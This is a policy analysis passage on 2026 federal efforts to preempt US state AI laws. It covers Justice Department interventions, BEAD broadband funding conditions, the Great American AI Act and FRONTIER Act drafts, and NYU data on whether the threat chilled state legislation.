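The attorney general announced the task force on 9 January 2026 in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. A briefing by the law firm Proskauer, *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

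The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, while allowing some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled on that argument. A federal victory would have had little bearing on California's or Illinois's frontier AI laws, because they do not deal with discrimination.

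The FTC proposed its policy statement on 1 July, almost four months late. The agency argued that federal regulation preempts laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. But Colorado had already repealed the act the FTC cited, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

In August the Justice Department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people. A federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In June the Associated Press had reported no sign that the administration had enforced the order by suing a state or withholding money (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026), which was true only if joining xAI's Colorado case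 did not count as enforcement. The department did not immediately tell reporters whether the Colorado case was part of the task force's work (Axios, 2026, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*).

The broadband threat applies to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which funds internet connections in places that lack them. The order covers only the money left over after states have paid to build networks, and it bars states from this money only as far as federal law allows. About $20 billion was on hold in June 2026, when the head of the agency running the program promised to issue guidance that summer, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

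In September the agency assigned some of the remaining money to a new round of bidding and postponed a decision on other uses (Neenan 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). At the end of that month, states were still waiting for full rules (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). In November California accepted BEAD funding but disputed its conditions on net neutrality and telephone service (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

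The delay made it hard for a legislature to know what an AI law might cost. The threat could affect states before anybody carried it out, as it did when Virginia shelved AI bills.

### Congress borrows the states' text

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have preempted far less than the 2025 moratorium and replaced the state duties with federal ones.

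| Proposal | State laws it would stop |
|---|---|
| Budget moratorium, 2025 | Those limiting, restricting or regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years (later five) |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Those adding obligations for AI developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, with no end date |
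| Trahan's plan, November 2026 | Only those less protective than the federal law |

The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft closely followed the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, the same deadline as in California's SB 53. It would also require them to hire a licensed verifier every six months, which went further than Illinois's annual audit. A Virginia bill had proposed a similar licensing scheme before legislators reduced it to a study.

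Both Democrats and Republicans criticized the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

In July, the sponsors introduced a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It defines a frontier AI framework in the same twelve words as the three state laws and uses the same compute and harm thresholds. It also lists nine topics that a framework must cover, in almost the same order as the states' ten. This is strong evidence that state law has spread to Congress, at least in a draft bill.

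The FRONTIER Act differs from the state laws in several ways. A loss of control over a model would count as a reportable incident even if it hurt nobody, which would close the gap that the hacking incidents of 2026 exposed in SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then in renewable periods of 90 days. The main duties would fall on developers that, over three years, had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties, so states would keep a role in enforcement.

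That summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the preemption clause targets. The clause covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are most of what those laws require. It does not mention whistleblowers, so the whistleblower protections in California, Illinois and Connecticut would probably survive. These protections would also matter more, because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

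The clause also does not clearly cover a ban on releasing dangerous models, as in SB 1047, or a power for state officials to shut a model down, as California's advisers proposed in November. Courts might still find that the rest of the Act preempts such rules by implication. If they did not, states could still adopt these stricter rules, even though the Act would displace the milder laws they have already passed.

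House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control the House from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would set a minimum and leave stronger state laws in place.

Someone would then have to decide which state laws are stronger, which is not always obvious. New York's law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline but requires no audit. If a federal law required audits and allowed 15 days for reports, a court could keep New York's deadline if it compared the laws provision by provision, but might find the entire state law preempted if it compared them as a whole.

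### Did the threat chill state legislation?

The best figures come from the NYU Center on Technology Policy, whose director, Scott Babwah Brennen, compared state laws enacted by 1 July of each year.

| | By 1 July 2025 | By 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States that had enacted AI laws | 39 | 29 |
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| AI laws per enacting state | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Data center laws enacted | 27 | 28 |

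The number of states passing laws fell by about a quarter, and the number of laws fell by a tenth. Federal pressure could have caused this by deterring hesitant legislatures while committed ones kept passing laws.

Legislative calendars explain part of the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so up to four of the ten missing states may not have been meeting. Ten of the 21 states without a 2026 law were still in session on 1 July. Even if all ten passed one, the 2026 total would be 39, compared with 46 in 2025.

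About 61 percent of states with Republican trifectas had enacted an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those with Democratic trifectas. If the threat of preemption worked through party loyalty, this gap should have been larger.

The broadband figures are also weak evidence. States that had enacted AI laws averaged $742 million in BEAD funding, and states that had not averaged $921 million, as one would expect if the money at stake discouraged legislators. But a few very large allocations affect these averages a lot. Once California, which enacted AI laws in September, joins the first group, the averages become about $780 million and $874 million, which halves the gap. (Babwah Brennen's article gives these last two figures the other way round, but only this order fits California's allocation of roughly $1.9 billion.)

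The subjects of the laws changed too. States passed many laws on chatbots and data centers, which overlap with the areas Trump had told his advisers not to preempt, and almost stopped passing broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. Babwah Brennen suspects that the order contributed to this shift, although he thinks chatbots and data centers would have attracted attention anyway. The Associated Press reported that legislators had retreated from broad bills because governors vetoed or derailed them. Colorado and Connecticut began narrowing their bills before the order, so governors probably had more effect than the order on algorithmic discrimination laws.

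The threat of preemption may have affected frontier AI bills more than a count of all AI laws suggests. Republican legislatures could respond to public concern by passing chatbot laws, which the federal government tolerated, instead of frontier AI laws, which it opposed. Frontier AI bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee all failed in 2026. But no Republican state had enacted a frontier AI law in 2025 either, so these failures can't show how much difference the order made.

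### An extra veto player, or a spur to act?

A state bill can become law without the federal government's agreement, but the federal government can have the same effect as a veto player if someone whose agreement is needed adopts its position. Utah's Republican House leaders may have done so with HB 286, which is like moving the committee chair's ideal law from 2 to 0 in the earlier example. Illinois's Democratic leaders had less reason to defer to Trump. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of SB 315, told the Associated Press that her state was "pretty independent".

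The threat of losing federal funding could influence Democrats too, as it did in Virginia. But the threat will probably weaken if states keep passing laws and none loses funding. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including bills from Republicans.

The threat could instead hurry states into acting before Congress can stop them, but there is little direct evidence for this. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, but her request for the bill three days before the order had already set her deadline. Acting first would not protect a state's law, because the June draft would have stopped states from keeping existing laws in effect, and the FRONTIER Act would stop them from enforcing theirs.

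A threat of preemption might also lead developers to accept uniform state laws, which Congress could then adopt as a national standard. But OpenAI backed Illinois's bill only after the Senate had rejected the moratorium, which suggests that it turned to the states because preemption had failed. It would have had less reason to help write another state law if it had expected Congress to preempt such laws soon.

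States do gain something by legislating early, because their laws become the status quo for bargaining in Washington. Suppose state laws already hold large developers to a strictness of 4 on the 0-to-10 scale, the House majority's ideal is 7 and the president's is 2. The president would accept only a weaker law and the House only a stricter one, so no federal law can pass. If no state had acted, the status quo would be 0, and both would accept a mild federal law of up to 4.

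The president's position may be moving. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the administration's attitude to AI's national security risks after the Mythos announcement. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for developers to share models with the government before release. If his ideal in the example rose to 6, he would accept any law between 4 and 8, and Congress could replace the state laws with a stricter federal one.
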